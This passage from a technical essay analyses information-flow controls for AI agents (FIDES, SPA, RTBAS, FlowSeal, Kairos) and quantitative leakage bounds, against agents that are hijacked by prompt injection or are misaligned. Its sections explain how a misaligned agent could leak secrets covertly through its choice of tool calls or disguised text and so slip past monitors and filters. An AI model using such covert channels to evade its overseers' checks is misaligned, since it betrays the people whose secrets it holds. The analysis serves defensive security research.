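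For nonmalicious code, Russo and colleagues combined explicit-flow tracking with a light analysis of the program's branching structure. Early trials on industrial code for logging and cleaning up input data suggested that the combination could give strong guarantees without too many false alarms. For malicious code, they argued that defenders should fully track implicit flows, and showed how to do so with a type system or a monitor.

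Implicit flows in honest programs are often harmless, but there are exceptions. King and colleagues describe a function that reports whether a secret number is greater than a number chosen by the caller. A caller who halves the remaining range each time can find a 32-bit secret in 32 calls. They also cite cryptographic software that could reveal its private key by reporting the stage at which a decryption failed. In both cases the programmer may be honest, and an outside attacker learns the secret by querying the program many times. Whether an implicit flow is harmless therefore depends on how often an outsider can query the program, and with what inputs, as well as on the programmer's intent.

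A hostile author can write a program that leaks data without anyone outside having to query it. Cavallaro, Saxena and Sekar found in *On the Limits of Information Flow Techniques for Malware Analysis and Containment* that taint tracking is quite robust for protecting benign software but weak against programs designed to evade it.

### Which side is an agent on?

A company can often guess whether ordinary code is malicious from where it came from. A logging library written by its own developers probably isn't, but a script from an unknown website may be. This doesn't work well for agents, because a model could be misaligned even if everyone who trained it meant well. The company can't settle the question by reading the model's source code either.

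A defender who wants protection against a misaligned agent should therefore treat it as malicious code. The JavaScript results offer little reassurance because they mostly describe accidental leaks, and there is no reason to expect the same pattern from a program that is trying to leak.

I also doubt that the evidence from honest code carries over fully to honest agents. A secret affects a branch in an ordinary program only where a programmer made it do so, whereas anything in an agent's conversation can affect any of its later choices. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) tested web agents with 180 shopping tasks on Amazon and eBay that mixed facts needed for the purchase with private facts irrelevant to it. For example, an agent looking for glucose test strips doesn't need to reveal that the user is divorced, but clicking on a filter for divorce-party supplies would suggest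 it. Nobody was attacking the agents, yet across 1,080 runs with two agent frameworks and three OpenAI models, they disclosed irrelevant facts through clicks, scrolling and navigation five times as often as through typed text. Instructions in the prompt did not solve the problem and sometimes made it worse.

The fivefold figure includes clicks on items that named the private fact outright, which are closer to explicit flows. The language model that judged each action also had access to the user's private facts and the agent's stated next goal, so a real website might have inferred less. The study used o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o, which are old by now. Still, it gives some reason to think that agents often behave in revealing ways even when they aren't trying to leak anything.

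Detecting such flows requires asking what the agent would have done with different data. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls an influence implicit when data control an agent's decision but their content doesn't appear in the result. The paper's auditing tool, NeuroTaint, first searches a sensitive tool call for traces of the source text, including paraphrases. If it finds none, it removes or alters the source and checks whether the agent would still have made the call. This second check is a version of the two-run comparison that defines noninterference.

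On the researchers' own benchmark of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint found about 94% of the flows present, and 92% of the flows it reported were real. These figures cover copied text and information carried between sessions as well as implicit influence. In the scenarios, outsiders plant text for the agent to read, and Cai and colleagues exclude hidden encodings of messages. The tool also relies partly on the model's written reasoning. It could be quite useful against hijackers, but the results do not establish how well it would work against a model that chooses how to leak.

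An agent is slower than a conventional program, which does help the defender. A loop can test millions of bits in a second, whereas an agent makes its tool calls a few at a time. If the briefing agent can signal only by choosing one of four websites, each visit carries at most two bits. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take at least 128 visits, all of them in the company's logs. Limiting the number of visits would therefore protect the key, but not the board's decision, which has four possible values and can be leaked in one visit.

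An agent that is allowed to write and run code can write the loop itself, which removes most of this advantage. The defender then faces ordinary malicious code, but at least has the source code to examine. The type system from the previous section would reject the bit-by-bit loop, since the loop assigns to `public` under a secret condition. False alarms may also be less of a problem than they were for human programmers, because the agent can rewrite rejected code and try again. The company would have to make sure the agent could not silence alarms itself, as the Civitas programmers did with their empty handlers.

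An agent that reads the memo before it writes the program can also put the board's decision into the program as a constant, and a checker that treats constants as public will accept the program. Noninterference compares two runs of the same program, so it doesn't protect a secret that has already influenced which program the agent wrote. The company could have the agent write the code before it opens the memo, or label the whole program, including its constants, as secret.

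## What do today's information-flow controls for agents guarantee?

Current information-flow controls for agents mostly leave the model unchanged and put the checks in the software around it. Costa and colleagues built one such system, FIDES, at Microsoft in 2025, and they state exactly which property it enforces and which it does not.

### The labeled loop

FIDES splits the agent loop into two ordinary programs, a planner and a planning loop. The planner stores the conversation and, after each message, chooses whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. The planning loop carries out that choice and checks labels as it does so.

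Each message has a confidentiality label and an integrity label. The user's request and the developer's instructions normally count as trusted and public. Tools label the data they return. For example, an email's label lets only its sender and recipients read it, and a page from the open web is labeled public but untrusted.

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a conversation influenced a model's response. FIDES therefore gives each response the join of the labels of everything the model received. In the simplest version, the conversation has a single label that can only become more restrictive.

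Before running a tool call, the loop applies a policy. Costa and colleagues give two main rules:

- **Consequential actions:** A call with real consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the call and all its arguments are trusted.
- **Confidentiality:** An argument may go into a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may read the argument.

The confidentiality rule limits the damage an outsider can do by hijacking the agent, but it does not prevent the hijacking. A hijacked agent could still email the memo, but only to people who were already allowed to read it.

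### Keeping the secret out of the conversation

FIDES hides tool results in variables so that one secret doesn't block the agent's later public actions. When a tool returns something that would make the conversation's label more restrictive, the planner stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and the planner fills in the contents just before the call.

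An agent often has to work with text that it should not see, so FIDES also provides an isolated model. This second model reads the variables that the agent names and answers a question about them. It has no tools, and its answer goes into a new variable. The briefing agent could then work as follows:

1. The agent opens the memo, which only board members may read. FIDES stores it as `#memo`, and the conversation stays trusted and public.
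2. The agent looks up trains, weather, exchange rates and news. These results are untrusted, so FIDES stores them as variables too.
3. The agent asks the isolated model to write a briefing from `#memo` and the four results. FIDES stores the answer as `#briefing` and labels it untrusted and readable only by the board.
4. The agent sends `#briefing` to the director. The policy can require a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text in the message. The director is on the board, so the call passes.

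The model that chose the websites had no access to the memo, so it cannot determine when the memo calls for a train journey. The low copy in secure multi-execution has the same limitation.

Some tasks require the agent to learn what a variable contains, such as adding a calendar event only if an email asks for a meeting. The agent can call the `inspect` tool, which reveals a variable and adds that variable's label to the conversation. It can also have the isolated model answer yes or no to whether the email asks for a meeting, and inspect only that answer. FIDES can record in the label how little information such an answer can carry.

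### What the tests measured

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. The benchmark plants instructions in the data the agent reads and counts how often the agent carries them out. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 planted instructions succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either.

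The ordinary agent with checks was therefore as secure as FIDES on this benchmark. The variables let the agent finish more of its work. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks on | FIDES, checks on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
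| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

On average, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent with checks. With o1, an early reasoning model, the advantage was 16 points. FIDES did worse on travel tasks because GPT-4o often misused the variables. Switching to o1 raised its score there from 41% to 68%. Both models are old, and newer ones would probably handle variables better.

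Some tasks failed because the policy worked as intended. Many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what an attacker would want it to do.

These results provide little evidence about keeping secrets from a misaligned agent, because the attacks were all prompt injections. In the tests, FIDES also hid results only when they were untrusted, never because they were confidential, and the researchers left out the restriction to short answers such as yes or no. The briefing example above follows the published design, but nobody has measured how useful an agent would be if it routinely worked that way.

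### The gap in the confidentiality rule

FIDES enforces explicit secrecy rather than noninterference, so the agent's choice of tool calls can still leak information. The two rules above show where this can happen.

Suppose the briefing agent inspects the memo. Its conversation is now labelled as readable only by the board. If it then types a destination into a web search, the search text inherits that label and the confidentiality rule blocks the call. But the company wrote the four look-ups in advance, so each could be a tool without arguments, such as `get_trains()`. The confidentiality rule checks a call's arguments, and these calls have none, so it allows them. The agent's choice of tool can reveal the board's decision.

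FIDES labels the choice of tool by giving each proposed call the label of the conversation that produced it, much as *pc* records the secrecy of a branch. However, its confidentiality rule does not use this part of the label. A company could write a stricter rule that does, but it would refuse `get_trains()` and every other publicly visible call after the memo entered the conversation. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too restrictive for this reason.

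Their formal definition of explicit secrecy is looser than the confidentiality rule in one respect. It describes a run as a series of tool calls whose arguments are already filled in, so anything the model retyped from the memo counts as a constant. A run in which the agent emailed the entire memo to a stranger would satisfy the definition, but the confidentiality rule would block the email, so a defender should rely on the rule.

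### Replacing the trusted model with a misaligned one

Costa and colleagues designed FIDES for a trusted model, but only some parts of the system depend on that trust.

The confidentiality rule applies regardless of the model's motives, because the loop assigns the labels and each response carries the label of everything the model has seen. A misaligned model can paraphrase or encode the memo, but the result is still labeled secret. A filter that looks for copied passages can miss such text. The isolated model could be misaligned too, since GPT-4o filled both roles in the tests. However, it has no tools, and its answers inherit the labels of what it read.

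This protection requires correct labels and complete coverage. Costa and colleagues used an email's addresses to infer who may read it, although people may have shared it more widely. If the agent can run code with network access, the policy has to count everyone the code could contact as a possible reader.

The rule on consequential actions offers much less protection. A trusted label means only that no untrusted data entered the conversation, and a misaligned model can leak the memo without any. Costa and colleagues note that a company could enforce this rule without the confidentiality rule, in which case any release of confidential data would happen in a trusted context and "can be assumed to be intentional". But a misaligned model may itself intend the release, and a company with only this rule would have nothing to stop the model from emailing the memo to anyone.

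Marking the model as untrusted would not fix this, because every call it proposed would then be untrusted and the rule would refuse all consequential actions. A company worried about misalignment would do better to enforce the confidentiality rule in every context and stop the agent from inspecting secret variables. The model could then neither write the secret into a public channel nor base its public actions on it, but the company would have to give up tasks in which those actions should depend on the secret.

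### Writing the plan first

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, August 2026) goes further and has the model write its whole plan before any tool runs. The design uses a small language with six kinds of step: retrieving a stored result, calling a tool, querying an isolated model, showing something to the user, branching and looping. A checker examines the plan, and an ordinary program then carries it out exactly as written. The planning model never sees what the tools return.

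Any `if` that depends on a tool's result now has to appear in the plan, where a checker can read it. In simplified notation, the briefing agent's leak might look like this:

    memo := open_memo()
    if memo.decision = "accept" then get_trains() else get_weather()

The checker applies essentially the rules of Volpano and colleagues, which were unusable when the branch was hidden inside a model. Both tool calls carry the secret *pc* label even though they have no arguments. The public websites may not receive anything secret, so the checker rejects the plan.

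SPA also handles secrets that reach the program as constants. Constants in a plan take the label of the user's request, and *pc* starts at that label too. If the director types the board's decision into the request and the company labels the request secret, the checker treats the whole plan as secret.

Girrens and Wang exclude alignment failures that arise independently of information flow from their threat model, but their confidentiality check doesn't rely on an honest planner. A misaligned planner must commit to its public actions before it sees the memo and write any dependence on the memo where the checker will find it. Of the systems discussed here, SPA comes closest to noninterference for an agent's choice of action. An observer might still learn something if a plan fails partway, because the executor stops at the first error.

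On AgentDojo, with the small model GPT-5.4 nano, turning on SPA's label check reduced the share of completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. It also reduced attack success from 0.4% to zero, by stopping four attacks out of 949. Fixing the plan in advance had already defeated nearly all the others.

Most of the rejected plans failed because they passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data. A company concerned mainly with secrecy could relax that requirement, which might allow many of these plans to run, although no test used the confidentiality check on its own.

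### Guessing what influenced the model

Other designs try to make labels less restrictive by estimating what the model used. One is *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), developed at about the same time as FIDES. Before the agent's next step, a screener picks out the parts of the conversation that the step needs, and RTBAS masks the rest so that its labels no longer count. The screener is either a second language model or a small trained network that uses attention scores, which measure how strongly a model's output depends on each part of its input. If the proposed call still breaks the policy, the system asks the user to confirm it.

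On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policies and reduced the usefulness of agents under attack by less than 2%. In a separate test of accidental leaks, it asked for confirmation as rarely as an ideal system would on all but one task.

Masking can also help against a misaligned model, because a model can't act on text that has been removed from its context. In the briefing example, though, the memo is relevant to the task, so the screener would probably keep it. The system would then have to ask the director whether the agent may look up train times. The request looks reasonable, and the director can't know that the agent would have made a different one if the board had rejected the offer.

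FlowSeal, introduced in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026), has a separate model judge whether outgoing messages reveal private data. It was designed for personal assistants that outsiders try to talk into disclosing such data. An interceptor written in ordinary code tracks which protected records the agent has read. When the agent tries to write to a recipient whose status is unknown, the interceptor sends those records and the proposed text to the separate model, which answers "SAFE" or "BLOCKED".

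In tests with eight kinds of attack, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best defense that relied on instructions alone. One of the attacks exploited an implicit flow, in which the agent's edits to a document revealed facts that it never wrote down. That attack extracted 75.6% of the sensitive items from an agent with strict written instructions, but only 2.3% from one protected by FlowSeal.

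A further test suggests how much harmless work a strict label rule would prevent. When the researchers replaced the separate model's verdict with an automatic "BLOCKED", the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. The case is extreme because every recipient in the test was unknown and the data owners ignored requests for permission. Still, it shows how much of FlowSeal's usefulness comes from the model's judgement.

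Shim and colleagues prove that nothing derived from a protected record reaches an outside destination unless the separate model makes a mistake. They also assume the agent would not leak on purpose. A misaligned agent would look for messages that the model misjudges, such as a request for train times, which contains nothing that resembles the memo. The theorem would still hold if such a message leaked information from the memo, because it makes an exception for the model's mistakes.

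Shim and colleagues also write that FIDES leaves all policy enforcement to the language model. But in the design that Costa and colleagues published, the planning loop checks the policy in ordinary code.

### Assuming the agent is hostile

The systems so far check tool calls, which is not enough if the agent can write a script that opens its own network connection. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, October 2026) presents Kairos, a system that checks file and network operations instead. The agent runs inside a small virtual machine, and all its actions on the outside world must pass through a monitor on the host computer, whether they come from a tool call or a script the agent wrote.

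Hempel and colleagues distinguish confinement from authorization. Confinement means that every outside effect passes through the monitor, that no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that nobody outside sees an effect the monitor refused. They assume the agent may be fully adversarial, and they note that confinement holds equally for a misaligned model. It requires that the host is sound, that there is no other way out of the virtual machine, and that the company serving the model does not collude with the attacker.

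Authorization, the decision about which effects to release, rests on much weaker assumptions. The monitor cannot see inside the agent, so it compares values. It checks whether a destination matches one from a trusted source and whether an outgoing message contains pieces of sensitive text. An agent can evade the text check by rewriting the text. Hempel and colleagues therefore assume that the agent does not deliberately disguise values, and they say that only confinement holds against an agent that does. They also exclude covert channels.

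Kairos can hold a doubtful effect until more evidence is available, then ask a language model or a person to decide. The agent keeps working in the meantime. With GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo, holding doubtful effects this way reduced attack success from 47.0% to 2.7%. Without attacks, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks, about the same as with no protection. It completed 42.7% when the monitor instead refused every doubtful effect. AgentDojo simulates its tools, so these figures measure how well Kairos makes decisions, not how well the virtual machine contains the agent.

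The briefing agent's leak would probably get through without any of this extra scrutiny. The policy immediately releases a request if it carries only public data and goes to an address named in the task. If the director's instructions list the four websites, each look-up meets both conditions, so the monitor would allow it, even though every request passes through the monitor and it could block any of them.

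Kairos could instead label each effect with everything the agent had read, as FIDES does. Hempel and colleagues acknowledge that this would be sound, but they expect the monitor would then have to defer nearly every effect after the first untrusted read. For secrets, the combination would close one of the gaps in FIDES, since an agent could no longer avoid the label check by writing its own script. To cover leaks through the agent's choice of action as well, the monitor would have to apply the label to requests that contain no secret text, and it would again refuse almost every public request.

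### Looking for influence afterwards

If blocking is impractical, a company can let the agent act and search its logs for implicit flows later. One tool for this is NeuroTaint, the auditing tool from April 2026 that estimates what an agent would have done with different data. Cai and colleagues report that NeuroTaint found 37 of the 40 cases of implicit influence in its benchmark, while their version of FIDES found 17.

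The comparison is a little unfair to FIDES, which is designed to block calls, not explain them. For the benchmark, the researchers treated it as a detector that raises an alarm when it finds a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool. Used this way, it also raised false alarms in 94 of 140 cases where both the source and the tool appeared but neither affected the other, while NeuroTaint raised one.

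The 37 cases are encouraging for companies worried about hijackers, because planted text usually makes an agent do something it otherwise would not. NeuroTaint has a language model judge whether the agent would have made the call without that text. A misaligned agent could easily pass that test. If the call is a request for train times on behalf of a busy director, the judging model may well conclude that the agent would have made it anyway, because it would be reasoning about how a normal agent behaves rather than how this one does.

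## How many bits can the choice of permitted action carry?

If noninterference would block too much of an agent's work, a company can use Lampson's last remedy, which is to accept some leakage and bound the channel's capacity. Researchers later developed this idea into quantitative information flow, a theory that measures leaks in bits. One of its results suits agents especially well because the defender only has to count the traces an observer could tell apart, without knowing what happens inside the model.

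### Two ways to measure a leak

Suppose the board can only accept or reject the offer, and an outsider sees only whether the briefing agent visits the train site. A channel matrix describes the agent's behavior with a row for each secret (accept or reject) and a column for each trace (visit or no visit). Each entry is the probability of that trace given that secret, so each row adds up to 1.

| Secret | Agent visits the train site | Agent does not |
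| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Reject | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The older measure of leakage comes from Claude Shannon's work on communication in the 1940s. The Shannon entropy of a secret is the average uncertainty about it:

    H(S) = sum over s of p(s) × log2(1 / p(s))

A secret with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with four has 2 bits. Shannon leakage, or mutual information, is the secret's entropy before the observation minus its average entropy afterward. If the board is equally likely to accept or reject, the outsider starts with 1 bit of uncertainty and still has about 0.88 bits on average after watching the agent, so the leakage is about 0.12 bits.

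Smith argued in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) that this average says little about whether an attacker could guess the secret. Smith's alternative starts from vulnerability, the chance of guessing right in one try. Before the observation, the best guess is the most likely secret. Afterwards, the observer can choose the best guess for each trace:

    V(S) = max over s of p(s)
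    V(S|O) = sum over o of (max over s of p(s) × p(o|s))

Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the factor by which the observation raises this chance:

    leakage = log2( V(S|O) / V(S) )

In the example, the outsider should guess "accept" after a visit and "reject" otherwise. These guesses are right 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 70% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who did not watch. The min-entropy leakage is log2(0.7 / 0.5), or about 0.49 bits, which is about four times the Shannon figure.

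The two measures can even disagree about which of two programs is worse. Take a 64-bit secret whose values are all equally likely. One of Smith's programs outputs the whole secret if it is a multiple of 8, and otherwise outputs 1:

    if secret mod 8 = 0 then public := secret else public := 1

Another program always outputs the last nine bits of the secret.

| | Whole secret if a multiple of 8 | Last nine bits |
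| --- | --- | --- |
| Shannon leakage | 8.2 bits | 9 bits |
| Min-entropy leakage | 61 bits | 9 bits |
| Chance of guessing the secret afterwards | 1 in 8 | 1 in 36 quadrillion |

By Shannon's measure, the program that outputs nine bits leaks slightly more. But the other program reveals the entire secret an eighth of the time, which would be disastrous if the secret were an encryption key.

Min-entropy leakage is the better measure here, although no single number can describe every threat. Smith also considers a program that always reveals all but the last three bits of the secret, and its min-entropy leakage is almost exactly the same as that of the program that tests for multiples of 8. An attacker who can make several guesses would prefer the program that reveals all but three bits, because it always leaves only eight candidates. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the attacker might prefer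 the program that tests for multiples of 8, which occasionally reveals the whole secret, because its output shows when a guess is safe.

### Counting the traces

Let N be the number of traces that the observer can tell apart. A deterministic agent, meaning one that always behaves the same way given the same inputs, produces exactly one trace for each secret. When the observer sees a trace, the best guess is the most likely secret among those that produce it. That secret had a probability of at most V(S) to begin with. Adding up over all N traces gives

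    V(S|O) ≤ N × V(S)
    leakage = log2( V(S|O) / V(S) ) ≤ log2 N

If N traces are possible, the leakage is at most log2 N bits. This counting bound holds for any agent and any initial probabilities of the secrets. Smith shows that the leakage equals log2 N when every trace can occur and all secrets are equally likely. Shannon leakage is also at most log2 N, because for a deterministic agent it equals the entropy of the trace, which is at most log2 N.

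Randomness in the agent's choices cannot push the leakage above this ceiling. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, gives the general formula for the most a channel can leak by the min-entropy measure:

    capacity = log2( sum over o of (max over s of p(o|s)) )

The formula adds up the largest entry in each column of the matrix and takes the logarithm of the sum. No entry exceeds 1, so the sum cannot exceed N. In the train example, the largest entries are 0.6 and 0.8. They add up to 1.4, which gives the 0.49 bits found above, whereas a deterministic agent could have leaked a full bit.

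Randomness added by the surrounding software is more dependable than the model's own, because a misaligned model can give nearly all the probability to the action it wants. Suppose the agent picks one of four websites, and half the time the software replaces its choice with a random one of the four. The largest entry in each column is then 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625, and the capacity falls from 2 bits to log2(4 × 0.625) = log2 2.5, or 1.32 bits. The protection weakens over repeated runs, because the agent can repeat the signal until the noise averages out. The random replacements also cause unwanted look-ups.

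Real agents can come close to the ceiling. In a September 2026 experiment by Dineen and colleagues, a receiving agent identified a four-valued secret 98.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. That accuracy corresponds to log2(0.988 / 0.25), or about 1.98 of the secret's 2 bits. This is a lower bound on the leakage, because a better receiver might have extracted slightly more.

The counting bound also covers observers who want something other than one exact guess. Mestel describes a result, called the "miracle" theorem, about observers who earn a payoff for their guess, such as a reward for near misses or for a correct answer within ten tries. Whatever the payoff rewards, an observation cannot multiply its expected value by more than it can multiply the chance of a single correct guess. A related result covers secrets that are only connected to what the agent read. The defender therefore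 doesn't have to predict which fact a misaligned agent would choose to leak.

This analysis assumes the worst case, in which the observer knows what each trace stands for. A later section covers how two agents could arrive at such a convention.

### Eight actions and twenty steps

Suppose the company now offers its agent eight fixed public requests instead of four. The agent may make up to 20 requests in a run and may repeat them. Someone watching the network sees which requests go out and in what order. There is one trace with no requests, eight with one request, 64 with two, and so on:

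    N = 1 + 8 + 8^2 + ... + 8^20 = (8^21 − 1) / 7 ≈ 1.3 × 10^18
    log2 N ≈ 60.2 bits

Each choice among eight requests carries 3 bits, so a run of exactly 20 requests carries 60 bits. The option of stopping early adds another 0.2 bits.

The total depends heavily on what the observer can see. The operator of the train site sees only visits to that site. If the operator ignores their timing, there are 21 cases to distinguish, from no visits to 20, which gives at most 4.4 bits. If the network watcher could also distinguish a short pause from a long one before each request, the figure would rise to about 80 bits. The next section covers timing. The count also assumes that the agent cannot write any part of a request. A search box that accepts 100 letters and spaces could carry about 475 bits in one call.

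Small restrictions on the agent can reduce the count considerably. For the original briefing agent with its four websites, the possibilities are:

| What the company permits | Distinguishable traces | Most the agent can leak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any of the sites, each at most once, in any order | 65 | 6.0 bits |
| All four sites, in any order | 24 | 4.6 bits |
| Any of the sites, in a fixed order | 16 | 4 bits |
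| Exactly one site | 4 | 2 bits |
| All four sites, in a fixed order | 1 | 0 bits |

The last row is Lampson's masking. Fixing the order while leaving the agent free to skip sites would probably inconvenience the director very little, and it cuts the leakage by a third, to 4 bits. That is still twice what the agent needs to leak the board's decision.

### A safe budget for one secret can be ruinous for another

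Whether 60.2 bits per run is a lot depends on what the agent has read.

| Secret | Size | Runs needed to leak all of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The board's decision | 2 bits | 1 |
| An encryption key | 128 bits | 3 |
| A terabyte of model weights | 8 × 10^12 bits | about 1.3 × 10^11 |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who stole them could run the model. If a company ran its agents a million times a day, leaking a terabyte of weights through this channel would take about 364 years, but a single request could leak the board's decision.

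The figure of three runs also overstates how safe the key is, because an attacker doesn't need every bit. Two runs can carry 120.4 bits of the 128-bit key, which would leave about 200 possible keys, and an attacker could try them all. Even one run could leave the key no stronger than a 68-bit one.

Malacaria (2006), in *Information theoretical analysis of bounded and unbounded channels in programming languages*, makes the point about size with a short loop:

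    public := 20;
    while secret < public do public := public − 1

If the secret is below 20, the loop stops when `public` equals it; otherwise `public` stays at 20. There are 21 possible outputs, so the program leaks at most 4.4 bits no matter how large the secret is. If all values are equally likely, someone who sees the output can guess a 10-bit secret about 2% of the time and a 16-bit secret about 0.03% of the time. Malacaria suggests that the result of such a program becomes safer to release as the secret grows.

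Malacaria distinguishes loops like this one, whose leakage stays bounded as the secret grows, from loops whose leakage grows without limit, such as the loop in an earlier section that copied a secret bit by bit. Leakage is bounded within a single run of 20 requests, but not across runs if the agent starts a new one every morning with access to the same secret.

### How limits on single calls add up

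Limiting each call is often easier for a defender than counting whole traces. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) describes a deterministic filter between the model and the outside world. Whatever the model writes, the filter passes on one of at most |D| + 1 possible outputs, so each message carries at most log2(|D| + 1) bits. With eight permitted requests (|D| = 8) and one further output, such as a refusal, the limit is 3.17 bits.

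The limits on how many bits each call can carry add up over calls. Two calls with at most 9 outcomes each have at most 81 outcomes together, and multiplying the counts adds their logarithms. Twenty calls can therefore carry at most 63.4 bits. This is slightly above the 60.2 bits found by counting traces, because it includes cases that cannot happen, such as an agent resuming after it has stopped. The limits also add across runs, and across different agents that have read the same secret.

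The sum of the per-call limits is an upper bound, and the actual leakage may be far lower. Smith compares password checks with the greater-than test described earlier, which can find a 32-bit secret in 32 calls. Each call to either one leaks at most 1 bit, but 32 password checks can distinguish only 33 cases, so together they leak about 5 bits. A defender who knows only the 1-bit limit per call has to plan for 32 bits of leakage over 32 calls.

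Adding up averages is riskier than adding up counts. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) argues that when outsiders question a language model to extract hidden information, N queries reveal at most N times the largest average leakage of any single query, even if each query depends on earlier answers. This bound can fail if the average assumes a questioner who knows nothing yet. For example, a service might reveal one digit of a six-digit code per query and send a 1,000-bit file to anyone who submits the full code. For a questioner who knows none of the code, no query leaks more than about 3.3 bits on average, because a guessed code is almost always wrong. But six queries reveal the code and a seventh returns the file, which is about 1,020 bits in total. Counting avoids this mistake because it includes the file's possible contents among the outcomes from the start.

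An outsider who runs one of the websites can also influence the agent through the pages the site returns. Mestel analyzes such exchanges as a system used by Alice, who has the secret, and Bob, who wants it. For a deterministic system, the defender counts the outputs that Bob could see under each of his possible strategies. The logarithm of the largest count is the most that can leak.

Mestel also proves that in a deterministic system with finitely many states, leakage grows either logarithmically or linearly with the length of the run, and gives an efficient algorithm to tell which. Logarithmic growth is comparatively safe. For example, if the software lets the agent send one fixed alert per run, at a step of its choice, a run of 1,000 steps has 1,001 possible traces, including the one with no alert, and leaks at most 10 bits. When leakage grows linearly, an agent that chooses among eight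 requests at every step could leak 3,000 bits in a run of the same length.

The theorem should apply to agents if we treat the software that checks tool calls as the system and the model as Alice. Alice may follow any strategy, so the result would not depend on the model's goals. The software would have to be describable with a finite number of states, as a filter with a fixed list of requests could be.

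### Labels that record capacity

FIDES, the Microsoft system from the previous section, builds a limit on capacity into its labels. When the isolated model answers a question about a hidden variable, the software can force the answer into a fixed format. Costa and colleagues rank the formats by how much information they can carry:

    yes/no ≤ choice from a fixed list ≤ free text

This rank is added to the ordinary label, so a yes-or-no answer drawn from an untrusted web page is marked as untrusted but limited to one bit. A policy can let that answer influence a payment while refusing free text from the same page. A company could write a similar exception for secrets, allowing a one-bit answer about the memo to affect a public action.

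This is sound for a single answer, because nothing computed from one bit can contain more than one bit about the secret. The trouble comes with repetition. The join of a label with itself is the same label, so further answers do not raise the rank:

    yes/no ⊕ yes/no = yes/no

An agent that asks one yes-or-no question about each binary digit of a 128-bit key receives 128 answers, each with the one-bit label. Together the answers contain the entire key, so a policy that releases anything with this label would release the whole key.

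Ranking the formats differently would not solve this, since every join has the same property. The company needs a separate count of the answers the software has released about each secret. Costa and colleagues designed the labels mainly to limit what hijackers can do. One yes-or-no answer leaves little room for planted instructions, but a misaligned model has more reason to keep asking questions.

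### Keeping a ledger

*Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a counter that adds up the influence a secret actually has. A small model on the user's device reads a private document, while a larger model in the cloud sees only what the user has agreed to share. The two write an answer together, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The cloud's operator is the observer. The system, ADLER, sends the cloud no messages other than parts of the answer, so it only has to limit what the answer reveals.

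For each token, software on the user's device does the following:

1. It builds a reference distribution from the cloud's reply alone. These are the probabilities the next token would have without the private document.
2. It shifts the probabilities toward tokens that the local model's reading of the document supports.
3. It measures how far the shifted distribution is from the reference and subtracts that amount from a budget.
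4. If the budget cannot cover the full shift, it applies a smaller one. Once the budget runs out, it samples from the reference.

In the basic version, the charge is the relative entropy between the shifted distribution q and the reference r:

    charge = sum over x of q(x) × log( q(x) / r(x) )

The same accounting could work for the briefing agent. Suppose a copy of the agent that has not seen the memo would choose each of the four websites a quarter of the time. Always choosing the train site would count as 2 bits, and half a bit would be enough to raise that site's chance from 25% to about 65%. The director would often get the train times on the right day, and an outsider who saw the request could not be sure why the agent made it.

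Yuan and colleagues measure budgets in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). They prove that a budget of 4 nats limits the chance of guessing a random six-digit code to 34%. A 4-nat limit on min-entropy leakage would keep that chance below 1 in 18,000. The guarantee is this weak because the ledger limits average information, which permits the pattern in Smith's example, where a program usually reveals almost nothing but occasionally reveals everything. Keeping the chance to 1 in 1,000 would require a budget of about 0.006 nats. A budget of 16 nats guarantees nothing for this secret, because the whole code contains only 13.8 nats. The ledger can use stricter measures of distance that limit rare large leaks, but the answers become less useful.

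Even a loose budget can greatly reduce how many problems the system solves. In one test, the researchers gave it math problems and hid every number from the cloud. With a very small local model and no limit, it solved 75% of them, and the ledger recorded an average of 71 nats. A budget of 64 nats reduced the share solved to 49%, 32 nats to 6%, and 16 nats to about 1%. Math problems use many nats because a worked solution has to use the private numbers. Short answers to questions about documents used far fewer, with a median of about 10 nats.

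Budgets also add up across answers, so ten answers about one document, each with a budget of 4 nats, can reveal up to 40 nats in total. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend keeping one ledger per document. A company with many agents would need one ledger per secret, shared by every agent and run that can read that secret.

The guarantee does not seem to depend on the local model's honesty, because ordinary software picks each token and does the accounting. That makes it more promising against misaligned agents than a rule that relies on the model's judgement. But the software needs access to the model's token probabilities, and the guarantee does not cover timing.

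### Limits on the rate

The US Department of Defense's 1985 *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, often called the Orange Book, set guidelines for how fast a covert channel may leak information, rather than how much it may leak in total. It treated a channel faster than 100 bits per second as high-bandwidth because many computer terminals of the day ran at about that speed. It considered channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings because removing them could be very costly. It also recommended that systems be able, where possible, to audit the use of any channel that might exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

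| Rate | Time to leak a 128-bit key | Time to leak a terabyte |
| --- | --- | --- |
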